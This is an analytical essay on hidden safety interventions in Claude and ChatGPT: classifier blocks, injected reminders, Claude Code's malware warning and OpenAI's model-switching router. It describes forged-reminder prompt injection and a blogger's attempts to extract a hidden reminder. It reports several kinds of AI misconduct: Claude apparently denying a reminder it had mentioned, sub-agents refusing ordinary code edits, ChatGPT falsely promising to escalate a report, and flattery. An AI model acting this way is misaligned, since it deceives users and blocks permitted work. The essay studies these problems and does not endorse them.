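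Some of the remaining false alarms were unrelated to science. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* lists harmless content that could set off the filter because it resembled an attempt to disguise something, such as encoded data, long system prompts with complicated conditions, and git commit hashes (the strings of letters and digits that identify each saved change to a program's code). The code-review firm handles such content every day, though its customers might never mention a pathogen. Anthropic advised developers to consider whether they needed to include such strings. The matching page for Anthropic's own apps, *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, suggested surrounding them with an explanation of what they were for.

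The other main remedy was again to use the older Sonnet 4, which Anthropic considered a lower weapons risk. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked user saw an error message and could continue the conversation with Sonnet 4, edit their own message or send feedback. Developers had to build the equivalent themselves, and Anthropic recommended software to detect a block, retry automatically with Sonnet 4 and keep a log. Developers could also ask for an exemption, but only for scientific or dual-use work.

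Switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4 could lower quality a lot. On OSWorld, a test of how well models operate a computer, Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4% and Sonnet 4 scored 42.2%, though both cost the same per token. The older model was probably good enough for a blocked question about a commit message, but it might do noticeably worse work on a long agent task. Anthropic's advice on automatic retries didn't mention telling the user about the switch, so whether users found out depended on the developer.

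## Reminders inserted into Claude's conversations and coding sessions

Response steering lets Anthropic act on a classifier's flag without blocking the answer. Anthropic says the added instructions change how Claude interprets and responds to a prompt in real time, and that the company stops Claude from responding altogether only in "a narrow set of cases".

Steering appeals to providers because doing it by mistake usually does less harm than blocking by mistake. If a classifier mistakes a shop's newsletter for spam, a block leaves the shop without a newsletter, while an added instruction about spam may barely change the text. A provider can therefore steer on weaker evidence than it would need to block. But the shop's owner can't see the instruction, and if the newsletter comes back oddly cautious, she will probably blame the model or her own prompt. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) reported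 that prompt modification was also among the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic agreed to make visible in June 2026.

### The six named reminders

Anthropic publishes system prompts for its own Claude apps. The one for Claude Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026 and included in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, lists six reminders and warnings that Claude might receive:

- image_reminder
- cyber_warning
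- system_warning
- ethics_reminder
- ip_reminder (presumably for intellectual property)
- long_conversation_reminder

Anthropic sends Claude a reminder when a person's message triggers a classifier or some other condition applies. Of the six reminders listed in the prompt, only the last has a stated purpose, which is to help Claude remember its instructions over a long conversation. Anthropic adds this reminder to the end of the person's message, and Claude should follow it if it is relevant and otherwise carry on as normal. The prompt gives neither the purpose nor the location of the other five.

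Anthropic also uses the prompt to prepare Claude for forged reminders. It promises never to use a reminder to loosen Claude's restrictions or ask Claude to act against its values. It warns that users can add text inside tags (short labels marking where a passage starts and stops) and claim that the text comes from Anthropic.

Anthropic's advice on tagged text has become stricter. In April 2026, it told Claude to be cautious with tagged text in a user's message if the text encouraged Claude to act against its values. By 9 November, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) told Claude to be cautious with such text in general, and especially if it encouraged such behaviour. The long conversation reminder also arrives in the user's message, apparently in tags, so the newer advice, read literally, tells Claude to be wary of a reminder that the same section tells it to follow.

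None of this covers developers, because the published prompts don't apply to the API. A developer writes their own system prompt, and Claude gets no list of reminders or advice about forged ones unless the developer includes them. Claude may still have learned something about both in training. Anthropic's description of response steering doesn't limit it to the company's own apps, so developers can't assume that Claude sees only what they sent.

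Even for the apps, Anthropic publishes only part of what Claude receives. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* index page, the published text for current models is one version, used in some chats with web search turned off, and other chats use unpublished versions. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), Willison describes asking Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations. Claude gave detailed rules that weren't in the published prompt and said that extra blocks of instructions follow the core prompt, depending on which features are on. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but this one fits what Anthropic says about unpublished versions. Willison also notes that Anthropic publishes no prompts for Claude Code, its programming tool, or Claude Cowork, a similar tool for office work.

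A user can therefore learn from the documentation that reminders exist, but not whether her own conversation contains one or what it says.

### Telling a real reminder from a forged one

A language model receives the system prompt, the user's messages and its own earlier answers as a single stream of text, with labels marking the parts. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), models judge who wrote a passage by how it sounds rather than by its label.

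Suppose a user asks Claude whether his proof is right, and Anthropic appends a tagged paragraph telling Claude to examine theories critically. Claude receives both as the user's message. The user could have typed the same paragraph himself, tags included, or pasted in a document where an attacker had planted it. The text has no signature that Claude could check.

Anthropic could avoid some of this confusion by putting every reminder in the system prompt, where its description of response steering places the added instructions, but the system prompt comes at the start, and models tend to attend less to it as a conversation grows. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes this problem in OPENDEV, a non-Anthropic programming agent. In long sessions, the model would declare a task finished too early, give up on fixing an error or keep exploring without limit. OPENDEV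 now inserts a short reminder just before the step where the model would otherwise go wrong.

They label these reminders as messages from the user. In early experiments they used the system label, but after 40 turns another system message blended into material the model was already partly disregarding. The model followed reminders with the user label noticeably more often. Anthropic hasn't said why it adds the long conversation reminder to the user's message, but the reason may well be the same. If so, Anthropic has accepted more doubt about who wrote the reminder in exchange for a better chance that Claude follows it.

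*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic trains Claude to have, says that Claude should normally presume Anthropic is not taking part in the conversation, and should doubt any message that claims to be from the company without proof. It also says that Anthropic will typically not interject in conversations; the reminders are an exception.

Claude's constitution treats requests for more caution differently from requests for less. If unverified text in the user's message claims to come from Anthropic or a developer, Claude should give it no more trust than it would give the user. But Claude can be less wary if the text asks it to be safer or more careful. In Anthropic's example, a developer's system prompt allows Claude to swear, but a message of uncertain origin in the user's turn forbids it. Claude can simply stop swearing, because it would do so if the user asked.

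This rule is sensible because obeying a forged permission could lead Claude to help with something dangerous, while obeying a forged request for caution makes it less useful for a while. The rule also fits Anthropic's promise that real reminders never loosen restrictions, because Claude can then follow most of them without working out who wrote them.

Someone who wants Claude to fail at a task could still exploit this rule by planting a fake safety warning in a web page or shared file, hoping that Claude will accept it because it asks for more care. The constitution offers some protection, since it tells Claude to treat instructions in documents and tool results as information, not commands. But this creates a problem for a provider that delivers its own genuine warnings alongside a file's contents.

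Claude can also make the mistake of following a reminder but attributing it to the wrong author. A user who gave no instructions about mental health will be confused, and perhaps offended, by a reply that mentions "your instructions" for handling it. Under the constitution, Claude should assume that the user may not be able to see a developer's instructions, and should not imply that the user wrote them. The published prompt helps in a similar way by stating that all six reminders come from Anthropic.

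### The long conversation reminder

The best-known of the six dates from when newspapers were reporting on people who had developed delusions while talking to chatbots. One of them, Allan Brooks, spent three weeks in May 2025 convinced, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had discovered a mathematical formula on which the world's future depended. Later that summer, The Wall Street Journal analysed 96,000 ChatGPT transcripts shared online. Its reporters read more than 100 unusually long ones and found dozens with delusional characteristics, according to Slashdot's *WSJ Finds 'Dozens' of Delusional Claims from AI Chats*.

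Anthropic told the newspaper in August 2025 that it had changed Claude's base instructions so that Claude would point out flaws and missing evidence in users' theories instead of validating them. If a person seemed to be experiencing mania, psychosis, dissociation or a loss of attachment to reality, Claude was to avoid reinforcing the related beliefs. Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025) summarises what Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, told The New York Times. She said that chatbots can have trouble recognising that a long conversation has become absurd, and that Anthropic had introduced a new system to address this. She didn't name the reminder in that summary, but her description fits it.

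Users soon saw the text itself, because it appeared in the reasoning that Claude displays before an answer. Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, quotes several passages, which cover four things:

- Claude should never open by praising a question or idea.
- It should evaluate theories critically instead of automatically agreeing.
- If it notices signs of the same four mental health symptoms, it should avoid reinforcing the beliefs.
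- It should give honest feedback even if the person hopes for something else.

The reminder mostly repeated existing rules near the end of the conversation, much as OPENDEV does. An August 2025 copy of Anthropic's *System Prompts* shows that the rule about praise was already in the prompts for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, word for word. The passages on theories and symptoms use the same phrases as the changed base instructions. This repetition supports Anthropic's later explanation that the reminder helps Claude keep its instructions in mind.

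There are good reasons to repeat the reminders. Brooks stopped believing his delusion after he took it to Google's Gemini. Longreads explains that Gemini recognised the problem because it received the whole fantastical scenario in one message, whereas ChatGPT had helped build it piece by piece. A fresh instruction to look critically at the theory might help a model deep in a conversation assess it a little more as Gemini did. Researchers at Stanford (2026) found a similar pattern in transcripts of 19 human-chatbot conversations, in which chatbots affirmed mistaken beliefs and offered comfort and attention without criticism. They recommend building safeguards into the systems' design.

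Better models may need reminders less. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested how a history of delusional conversation affects a model's answers. The history made weaker models less safe, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 intervened more. This comparison doesn't measure how much any reminder contributes, but it suggests that the danger of long conversations depends heavily on the model, and that a reminder written for the models of 2025 could become unnecessary for later ones.

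A provider can also change a reminder much faster than it can retrain a model. When newspapers are reporting a new kind of harm every week, an imperfect instruction now is probably more useful than a better-trained model in six months. For the related problem of conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes combining model training with product changes, and using the system prompt as one way to shape Claude's behaviour.

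The complaints were mainly about tone. Fitzgerald describes a pattern in which the reminder interrupts productive work, Claude turns critical and distant, and the conversation becomes an argument about the reminder. He quotes a user who said this happened in every recent conversation that got long enough and made Claude essentially unusable for extended work. He compares the experience to hearing a restaurant manager order the waiter, over an intercom, to stop being friendly to your table.

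Fitzgerald's evidence consists of such reports and a case study of an unnamed user, so it can't establish how many people noticed a change or how large it was. Some of his paraphrases are also harsher than the text. He says Claude receives instructions to scan users for symptoms and to treat long conversations as suspicious in themselves. The passages he quotes cover what Claude should do *if* it notices signs of illness, and none of them describes long conversations as suspicious. Still, a model given text about psychosis just after a user's question might start looking for it.

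This is made worse because, by Fitzgerald's account, the reminder appears regardless of what the conversation is about, so a novelist on chapter twelve gets the same text as someone in a manic episode. Suppose one long conversation in 1,000 involves a delusion, and Claude, prompted by the reminder, wrongly sees signs of one in 1% of the others. It would then raise misplaced concerns in about ten conversations for every one that involves a delusion. An unwarranted question about someone's sanity is also more upsetting than an unwarranted spam warning. Sending the reminder only when a classifier detects signs of distress would spare most users, but it would miss some of the people the reminder is meant to help.

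Fitzgerald argues that safety systems should run invisibly or be part of the model's training, because users who watch themselves being assessed lose trust. He has a point about the text, which Anthropic wrote for Claude and which reads coldly to the person it concerns. But hiding the text would remove the explanation for Claude's change of tone without preventing the change. The novelist would find Claude less enthusiastic about her book without knowing why. Fitzgerald also asks Anthropic to tell users what changes and why, get their consent first and let them opt out, and it is hard to see how a company could do that invisibly. Part of his case therefore supports disclosure in advance, in words written for users.

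Anthropic has since changed the surrounding instructions. The August 2025 copy of the prompts for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 has no section on reminders. By April 2026, Claude had permission to ignore the long conversation reminder when it wasn't relevant. In the Opus 4.7 prompt, Anthropic also told Claude that a reasonable disagreement doesn't count as detachment from reality. It told Claude to share any concern about symptoms openly and to use a warm tone without condescending assumptions about people's judgment.

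In the November 2026 prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic goes further, telling Claude that it can validate a person's emotions without validating false beliefs. Claude should also raise any concerns kindly and avoid "recounting or auditing the conversation", which may be a response to users' complaints about long arguments. The published prompts don't include the reminder's text, so outsiders can't tell from them whether Anthropic softened it too.

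### The ethics reminder that Claude denied

Users could at least read the long conversation reminder. In May 2026 a blogger asked Claude whether another of the six reminders existed in practice and got contradictory answers.

usize (2026), in *The First Rule of Ethics Reminders*, wanted to see from the outside how a provider changes the text that reaches a model. The first test message was "How are you?" written backwards, on the theory that disguised text might set off an automated check. Claude Opus 4.7's visible reasoning contained the sentence "The ethics reminder seems to have triggered automatically, but there's nothing harmful here." usize then sent a scrambled follow-up asking about it, and Claude answered that there was no ethics alert.

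The same thing happened in a second session. When usize showed Claude a screenshot of its own reasoning, Claude replied "Ah, got me! :D" and began describing its system prompt, but then suggested that it all might have been a hallucination. usize then asked for the reminder's exact text, using unusual characters. In its reasoning, Claude mentioned an instruction in the reminder that users shouldn't be made aware of it. The chat ended after usize told Claude that Claude had leaked part of the reminder. From then on, usize was moved from Opus 4.7 to the older Sonnet 4 on every test of this kind.

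At least three explanations fit the first exchange:

| Explanation | Why the reasoning mentioned a reminder | Why the next answer denied it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic inserted a reminder and told Claude to keep it secret | Claude had just read it | Claude concealed it |
| Anthropic inserted a reminder for one turn only | Claude had just read it | The reminder was gone, and Claude found no trace of it |
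| Anthropic inserted nothing | Claude guessed, using a name from its system prompt | The denial was correct |

usize leaves the question open. The blogger warns that models often confabulate about their own workings, meaning that they produce plausible but invented accounts, and that a consistent story over many turns doesn't rule this out. Asking about the same thing in the same way can produce the same invention each time.

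usize is suspicious partly because Claude mentioned the reminder in its reasoning before anyone had asked about it, which is one of usize's main reasons. But Anthropic's April system prompt for Opus 4.7 already lists ethics_reminder and explains that a classifier can trigger such messages. A model that has read this and then receives a greeting spelled backwards could easily infer that it was being tested and that a reminder had fired. usize acknowledges that Claude would readily admit that the name was in its system prompt.

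The loss of access to Opus 4.7 is harder to attribute to the model's imagination, since the system around Claude controls access. It shows that something flagged the messages, but not that an ethics reminder was involved, because Anthropic's weapons classifiers were already known to react to harmless encoded text, and Anthropic had recommended Sonnet 4 as the substitute after such blocks. Anthropic also says in *Our Approach to User Safety* that it may temporarily make its detection more sensitive for users who repeatedly violate its policies, which would fit usize's guess that the account now carried a security flag.

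The downgrade also spoiled the most useful test. To see whether Claude would invent details about a fake reminder too, usize tried asking about a "reversed text reminder", which almost certainly doesn't exist, but the requests went to Sonnet 4. Finally, usize let Claude read the unfinished blog post, and Claude again treated the ethics reminder as real in its reasoning. This adds very little evidence that the reminder exists, because Claude had by then read the blogger's whole theory.

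A better experiment would send the same reversed greeting many times through the API, where Anthropic's published prompt is absent, and compare the results with and without the six names in the system prompt. If Claude's reasoning mentioned an ethics reminder only when the name was there, Claude would most likely be guessing. If it also mentioned one without the name, a real insertion would seem more likely, although Claude might know the name from training.

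For now, confabulation seems the simplest explanation of the first exchange, and the evidence for a secrecy instruction is weak. If one did exist, it would be in tension with Anthropic's standards. Under the constitution, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it talks to, though it may decline to reveal things. Claude could have kept a reminder secret by saying that it couldn't discuss its instructions. A flat denial would be deception if the reminder was still in Claude's context and an honest mistake if it wasn't, and the person reading the denial can't tell which.

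### The malware warning in Claude Code

Claude Code reads and edits files on a programmer's computer, often for long stretches without supervision. Its reminders matter more than those in a chat because one session can contain so many. Piebald, which has its own programming tool, keeps a public catalogue of Claude Code's prompts. In January 2026 the catalogue, *Claude Code System Prompts*, listed about 40 system reminders. Many reminders in programming agents are unrelated to misuse. OPENDEV's, for example, include prompts to finish a to-do list or recover from an error.

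The malware warning does concern misuse. When Claude reads a file, Claude Code attaches a warning to the contents that Claude should consider whether the file is malicious. Claude may explain malicious code but must refuse to improve it. The rule in the Claude apps is stricter, since the November 2026 prompt forbids even explaining such code. The difference is reasonable because security staff often have to work out what a malicious program does.

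The cost comes from repetition. At about 400 tokens per read, a session with 50 to 100 reads gets

400 × 50 = 20,000 tokens, up to 400 × 100 = 40,000 tokens

of the same warning. If the model can take in 200,000 tokens at once, the warnings use up 10% to 20% of that space. For a model with room for a million tokens, the share is only 2% to 4%.

The amount of text that the model processes can be much larger, because an agent normally sends the whole session again with each request. If each of *n* reads adds a warning of *w* tokens and is followed by one request, and the warnings stay in the history, the total over the session is

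*w* + 2*w* + … + *nw* = *wn*(*n* + 1)/2

With *w* = 400, this comes to 510,000 tokens for 50 reads and about 2 million for 100. Providers usually charge much less for recently processed text, so the cost grows more slowly than the token count. The user still pays for these safety reminders, which mostly repeat the same message to Claude about her own files.

The warning has also caused refusals in sub-agents, which are separate model sessions that handle parts of a job for the main one. Programmers have reported sub-agents that read ordinary project files and then refused to edit them, treating the warning as a ban on changing any code. The ban is meant to apply only to malware, but a model can miss that condition if it reads the instruction to refuse in isolation.

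Sub-agents are probably more prone to this than the main session because they have less context. The main session's context includes the programmer's description of the project and perhaps edits to a dozen harmless files. A sub-agent might start with two sentences of instructions and a file, so the warning makes up much more of its context. At the code-review firm, Claude could correctly plan a repair to a login routine and then hand it to a sub-agent that refuses to edit the code. The engineers would see the job fail halfway with a refusal about malware, which nobody had mentioned.

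The warning arrives with a file's contents. Under the constitution, Claude should treat instructions in such material as information, so a cautious model might treat the warning as possibly written by an attacker. It might also follow the warning because it is a request for more caution, as happened in the refusals. Anthropic would need Claude to trust this warning but distrust similar text in the same place, and a malicious file could easily include a copy of the real warning.

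Anthropic could reduce the cost and the refusals by stating the rule and its condition explicitly at the start, and repeating them only when a classifier finds something suspicious in a file. Claude would lose some of the benefit of a recent reminder and might be slower to notice malware late in a long session. That seems a reasonable trade for a tool whose users mostly work on their own software.

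Anthropic has moved in this general direction with its newer models. In July 2026 it said it had cut 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*. Tariq Shihipar, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, said that the Fable 5 models work better with a smaller prompt and that Anthropic now tries to steer them through context instead of hard rules. The malware warning is one of the older hard rules, but it comes with the files, not in the system prompt, so shortening the prompt wouldn't by itself remove it.

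Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's prompts, so programmers who want to know whether a reminder has changed have to rely largely on outsiders. Piebald updates its catalogue within minutes of each release, and by 17 April 2026 its changelog covered 157 versions. A team whose sub-agents suddenly start refusing work can compare two versions there and look for a changed instruction. Outsiders can inspect what Claude Code sends because it runs on the programmer's own machine, but they can't inspect instructions that Anthropic adds on its own servers.

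## ChatGPT's switch to another model in emotional conversations

Anthropic tried to make Claude safer in troubling conversations by giving it extra instructions. OpenAI had the same problem with ChatGPT, and in September 2025 it began passing some messages to a different model. A subscriber could select GPT-4o, write something emotional and get a reply from a version of GPT-5.

Many users cared a lot about which of the two models answered. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model flatter people too much. When GPT-5 became the default in August, users complained that it had forgotten their rapport. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes how OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. So by September, people who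 used GPT-4o in ChatGPT had generally chosen it and were paying for access.

### The announcement, the discovery and the explanation

OpenAI announced on 2 September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the person had selected. It gave the example of conversations with signs of "acute distress". Reasoning models are slower and work through a problem before answering. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between them and faster models, and OpenAI planned to use it for these conversations too.

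OpenAI didn't announce when the switching started. On 27 September, users reported on X that other models were answering their messages. Digitpatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities* says that GPT-4o conversations in particular were moving to an unfamiliar model.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the next day that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system for "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The system could switch temporarily to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed to take extra care, and it decided separately for each message. ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked.

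Some critics' claim that the router was secret is only partly fair, because OpenAI had published the plan almost four weeks earlier, including that it would override the user's choice of model. But a subscriber who had read the post would probably have expected the switch only in a crisis, and she couldn't have learned from it when the testing began or whether it had affected her own conversation.

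### What users inferred from the data

ChatGPT's servers send technical data to the browser with each answer, and users searched this data for the name of the model that had responded. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined 48 exchanges from one user's conversations. When a switch occurred, the data showed that the answer came from "gpt-5-chat-safety" and that an "autoswitcher" had overridden the selected model.

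Turley didn't use that label, though it fits his description of a GPT-5 model for sensitive topics. The Decoder reported a second label, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", which users linked to requests that might be illegal. That link is also an inference. (OpenAI has separately rerouted suspected hacking requests in Codex, its programming tool.)

Lex reports two similar requests that went to different models. "Distil that last reply for me" went to the model the user had selected, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. Nexus was the user's name for ChatGPT's persona. Another switched message contained only a mild expression of pleasure. None of these messages suggests distress, so the router was not switching models only in crises.

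Lex goes further and concludes that any sign of a personal relationship with the model triggers the switch. The data can't establish this because it shows which model answered, but not why. The paired requests differ in the praise, the name and the wording, and they came at different points in a conversation. OpenAI's router uses the conversation's context, so an earlier message could have triggered the switch. The analysis covers GPT-5's automatic mode, not GPT-4o, and Lex used another language model to process the data.

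Context might also explain why the switch didn't always feel temporary. In the OpenAI forum post *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber complained that ChatGPT stayed on a restrictive version of GPT-5 whatever he did. OpenAI's support staff told him about the routing test, but he suspected a bug. If the router reads earlier messages each time, one emotional message could cause a switch on every later turn, even though the system decides message by message.

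Telling users which model is active only when they ask is an awkward form of disclosure, because they must already suspect a switch. They must also trust the answer, and ChatGPT had a poor record of describing its own workings. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed the transcripts of Allan Brooks, who came to believe he had discovered a world-changing formula. When Brooks wanted to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely said it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review.

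Some users saw a notice without asking. *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, another forum complaint, describes a "GPT-5 used" label that appeared on replies while the menu still showed GPT-4o. The label gave no reason for the change, and the user couldn't tell whether the model or the label was wrong.

### Why OpenAI overrode the user's choice

OpenAI had already acknowledged, in a post about changes to ChatGPT, that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. In late August, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. The same week, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI didn't give lawsuits as a reason for the router, but they were an obvious incentive to act quickly.

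The technical argument for the switch was that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. Like a reminder, a switch can also be introduced faster than a retrained model, and it doesn't affect other conversations.

One argument for ignoring the user's selection is that the people most at risk from an overly agreeable model may be the most determined to keep it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If OpenAI had offered a simple way to turn off the switching, someone deep in a delusion might well have used it. Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so automated detection could plausibly have helped in his case.

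### How common these conversations are, and who judged the answers

On 3 October OpenAI released a version of GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, trained to respond better to distress. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it now handled such messages as well as the reasoning model did. The router therefore began sending sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected a non-reasoning model, such as GPT-4o, which gave people a faster reply.

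Later that month, OpenAI published estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Reduction in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
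| Reduction compared with the August GPT-5, in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Share of acceptable answers in automated tests, August GPT-5 to October GPT-5 | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

Of every million people who used ChatGPT in a week, about 700 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 1,500 showed explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and about 1,500 showed signs of heightened attachment. The groups overlap somewhat, and the figures are not diagnoses.

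For the comparison with GPT-4o, more than 1,800 answers were judged by psychiatrists and psychologists from a network OpenAI had assembled, some of whose members also helped write model answers. The raters agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If half the answers were undesirable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians' agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect. The improvement is probably real, but the exact percentages depend on who judged the answers.

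OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that another language model graded the automated tests. Those tests have the most dramatic results, partly because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. The clinicians' comparison is more relevant to someone who had selected GPT-4o, since it compares that model with the one that replaced it after 3 October. But it doesn't measure the "gpt-5-chat-safety" model that users found in September.

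The figures also cover only difficult conversations. They are a good reason to switch models when a user is suicidal, but they don't show that a user who thanks ChatGPT warmly gets a better answer from the replacement model.

Mistaken switches were probably common. OpenAI acknowledged that detecting enough of these rare conversations means tolerating some false positives. The three categories make up at most 0.09% of messages. At that rate, if a classifier caught 90% of those messages and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the rest, about one in seven of its flags would be correct. OpenAI hasn't published the router's error rates or the number of messages it switched, and the real trigger was broader than these three categories.

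As with Claude's reminders, switching models by mistake usually does less harm than wrongly blocking a response, but it could still disrupt the work of a novelist who has spent weeks developing a character's voice with GPT-4o.

### What the subscribers objected to

Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users couldn't disable the router and that it wasn't clear when a switch happened. One subscriber he quoted called the model menu "basically UI theater". Others compared the experience to watching television with parental controls locked on in a house without children.

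The complaint about payment is strong. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o as a benefit for subscribers, then replaced it in some of the conversations where they valued it most. Lex, a user, argues that this might be a deceptive trade practice under Australian consumer law, though OpenAI's advance announcement would weaken that argument. Still, a customer who selects one product and receives another can reasonably expect to be told on screen.

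For some people, the choice of model also affected their income. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) studied posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Users described learning the model's quirks and building work processes around its answers. They wanted control over a tool they depended on, and silently substituting another model makes any such work process unreliable.

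Many users also felt that OpenAI was treating them as unwell. OpenAI had justified the router by citing acute distress, so anyone who discovered a switch could conclude that the system had classified them as being in crisis. Lex makes this objection about people who had only expressed affection. The Decoder reported that critics found the system patronising and thought it blurred the line between protecting children and restricting everyone.

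OpenAI could have met much of this criticism without letting users turn off the switching, by adding a small label to each answer that named the model used. The label would have informed subscribers without commenting on their mental health. The "GPT-5 used" label came close, but it needed to be consistent and to link to an explanation. A warning that the system had detected distress would be riskier, since it could alarm a person in crisis and would insult many people who weren't.

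The complaints don't show how typical these experiences were. People who disliked a switch had more reason to post about it than people who never noticed one or who got a better answer when they were upset.

### How people judge refusals in experiments

Researchers have run controlled tests of how people react to refusals, but not of how they react to a hidden change of model. For *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues recruited 480 people in the United States, who each rated eight answers. Participants received a question and a harmless or harmful motive for asking it. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a book or looking for ways to offend people.

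Each participant saw four full answers and four refusals, one of each type. For some participants the chatbot refused the harmful requests, and for others it refused the harmless ones. They rated each answer from 1 to 7 immediately afterwards. The reported effects give these averages:

| Type of answer | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 |
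| General information without usable details | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 |
| Refusal with an offer of related information | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 |

A flat refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points, while giving general information lowered it by 1.41. The wording of a refusal made a large difference, which supports OpenAI's decision to continue the conversation with a more careful model instead of ending it.

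How well the answer matched expectations accounted for much more of the variation in satisfaction than the motive did. This helps explain the anger over GPT-4o, since subscribers had chosen a specific model and expected it to reply. A weakness of the measure is that participants rated both the match and their satisfaction right after reading each answer, so someone annoyed by a reply would probably mark it down on both.

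The transparency scores are a reason for caution about relying on user satisfaction. Zheng and colleagues designed the general answers to look cooperative but be vague, without saying that anything was missing. Participants still rated them about as transparent as refusals that gave a reason. People can't object to a restriction they haven't noticed, and the experiment didn't test how they would feel if they found out. Many OpenAI subscribers were furious when they found out that ChatGPT was switching models.

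Explanations may also help less when refusals are frequent. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States answers to 18 factual questions. Some participants saw no refusals, while others saw two or four, with or without a reason. With two refusals, adding a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, satisfaction was 1.24 without a reason and 1.41 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If people react similarly to model switches, a notice would help most when switches are rare.

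Participants also preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate than true ones. This supports OpenAI's view that it shouldn't simply give people the model they like best, because a person can enjoy GPT-4o's agreement and still be worse off for it.

Both experiments leave out much of what happens in an emotional conversation. Nahar and colleagues' chatbot refused because it lacked information or had found conflicting information, not for safety reasons. Zheng and colleagues used single questions with invented motives, and none of their participants was seeking comfort after months of talking to the same model. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) comes closer. It draws on a survey of 53 people and 16 interviews, with participants who were mental health professionals or used chatbots for support. It found that people's experience of a refusal starts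 with what they expected and continues through what happens afterwards. In *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025), users describe scripted safety messages as rejection and say they have to "fight with AI to get empathy".

These studies are small or rely on users' own accounts, but they show why a switch might hurt even when clinicians prefer the new answer. Someone who was confiding in GPT-4o can feel abandoned when a sensible reply comes in an unfamiliar voice, though it may still be the right reply.

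### The end of GPT-4o in ChatGPT

OpenAI soon tried to offer some of GPT-4o's manner without using the old model. On 14 October 2025, Altman promised a new version of ChatGPT that would let users choose a personality more like the one people had enjoyed in GPT-4o.

In December OpenAI removed the automatic router for people on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* attributes this to user preferences, the expense of reasoning models and, according to an unnamed source, a fall in daily use caused by slow answers. The change also ended the automatic switch to another model when these users showed signs of distress. OpenAI justified this by saying that the new default, GPT-5.2 Instant, did better on safety tests.

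The router stayed on for Plus and Pro subscribers, the group that had complained about it. This makes some sense, because they could still select older models, and people on the cheaper plans now got the improved default.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 15 days after announcing its retirement. On the same day, it retired the original GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking, the models that had stood in for GPT-4o. API access didn't change at that point, so developers could still build products on GPT-4o.

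OpenAI has since added safeguards that don't depend on which model a person selects. In 2026 it introduced safety summaries, which let ChatGPT use short notes about earlier warning signs in later conversations. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and intends them for rare, high-risk situations. It also announced a feature that lets an adult user name a trusted contact, whom OpenAI can notify if the user may need support.

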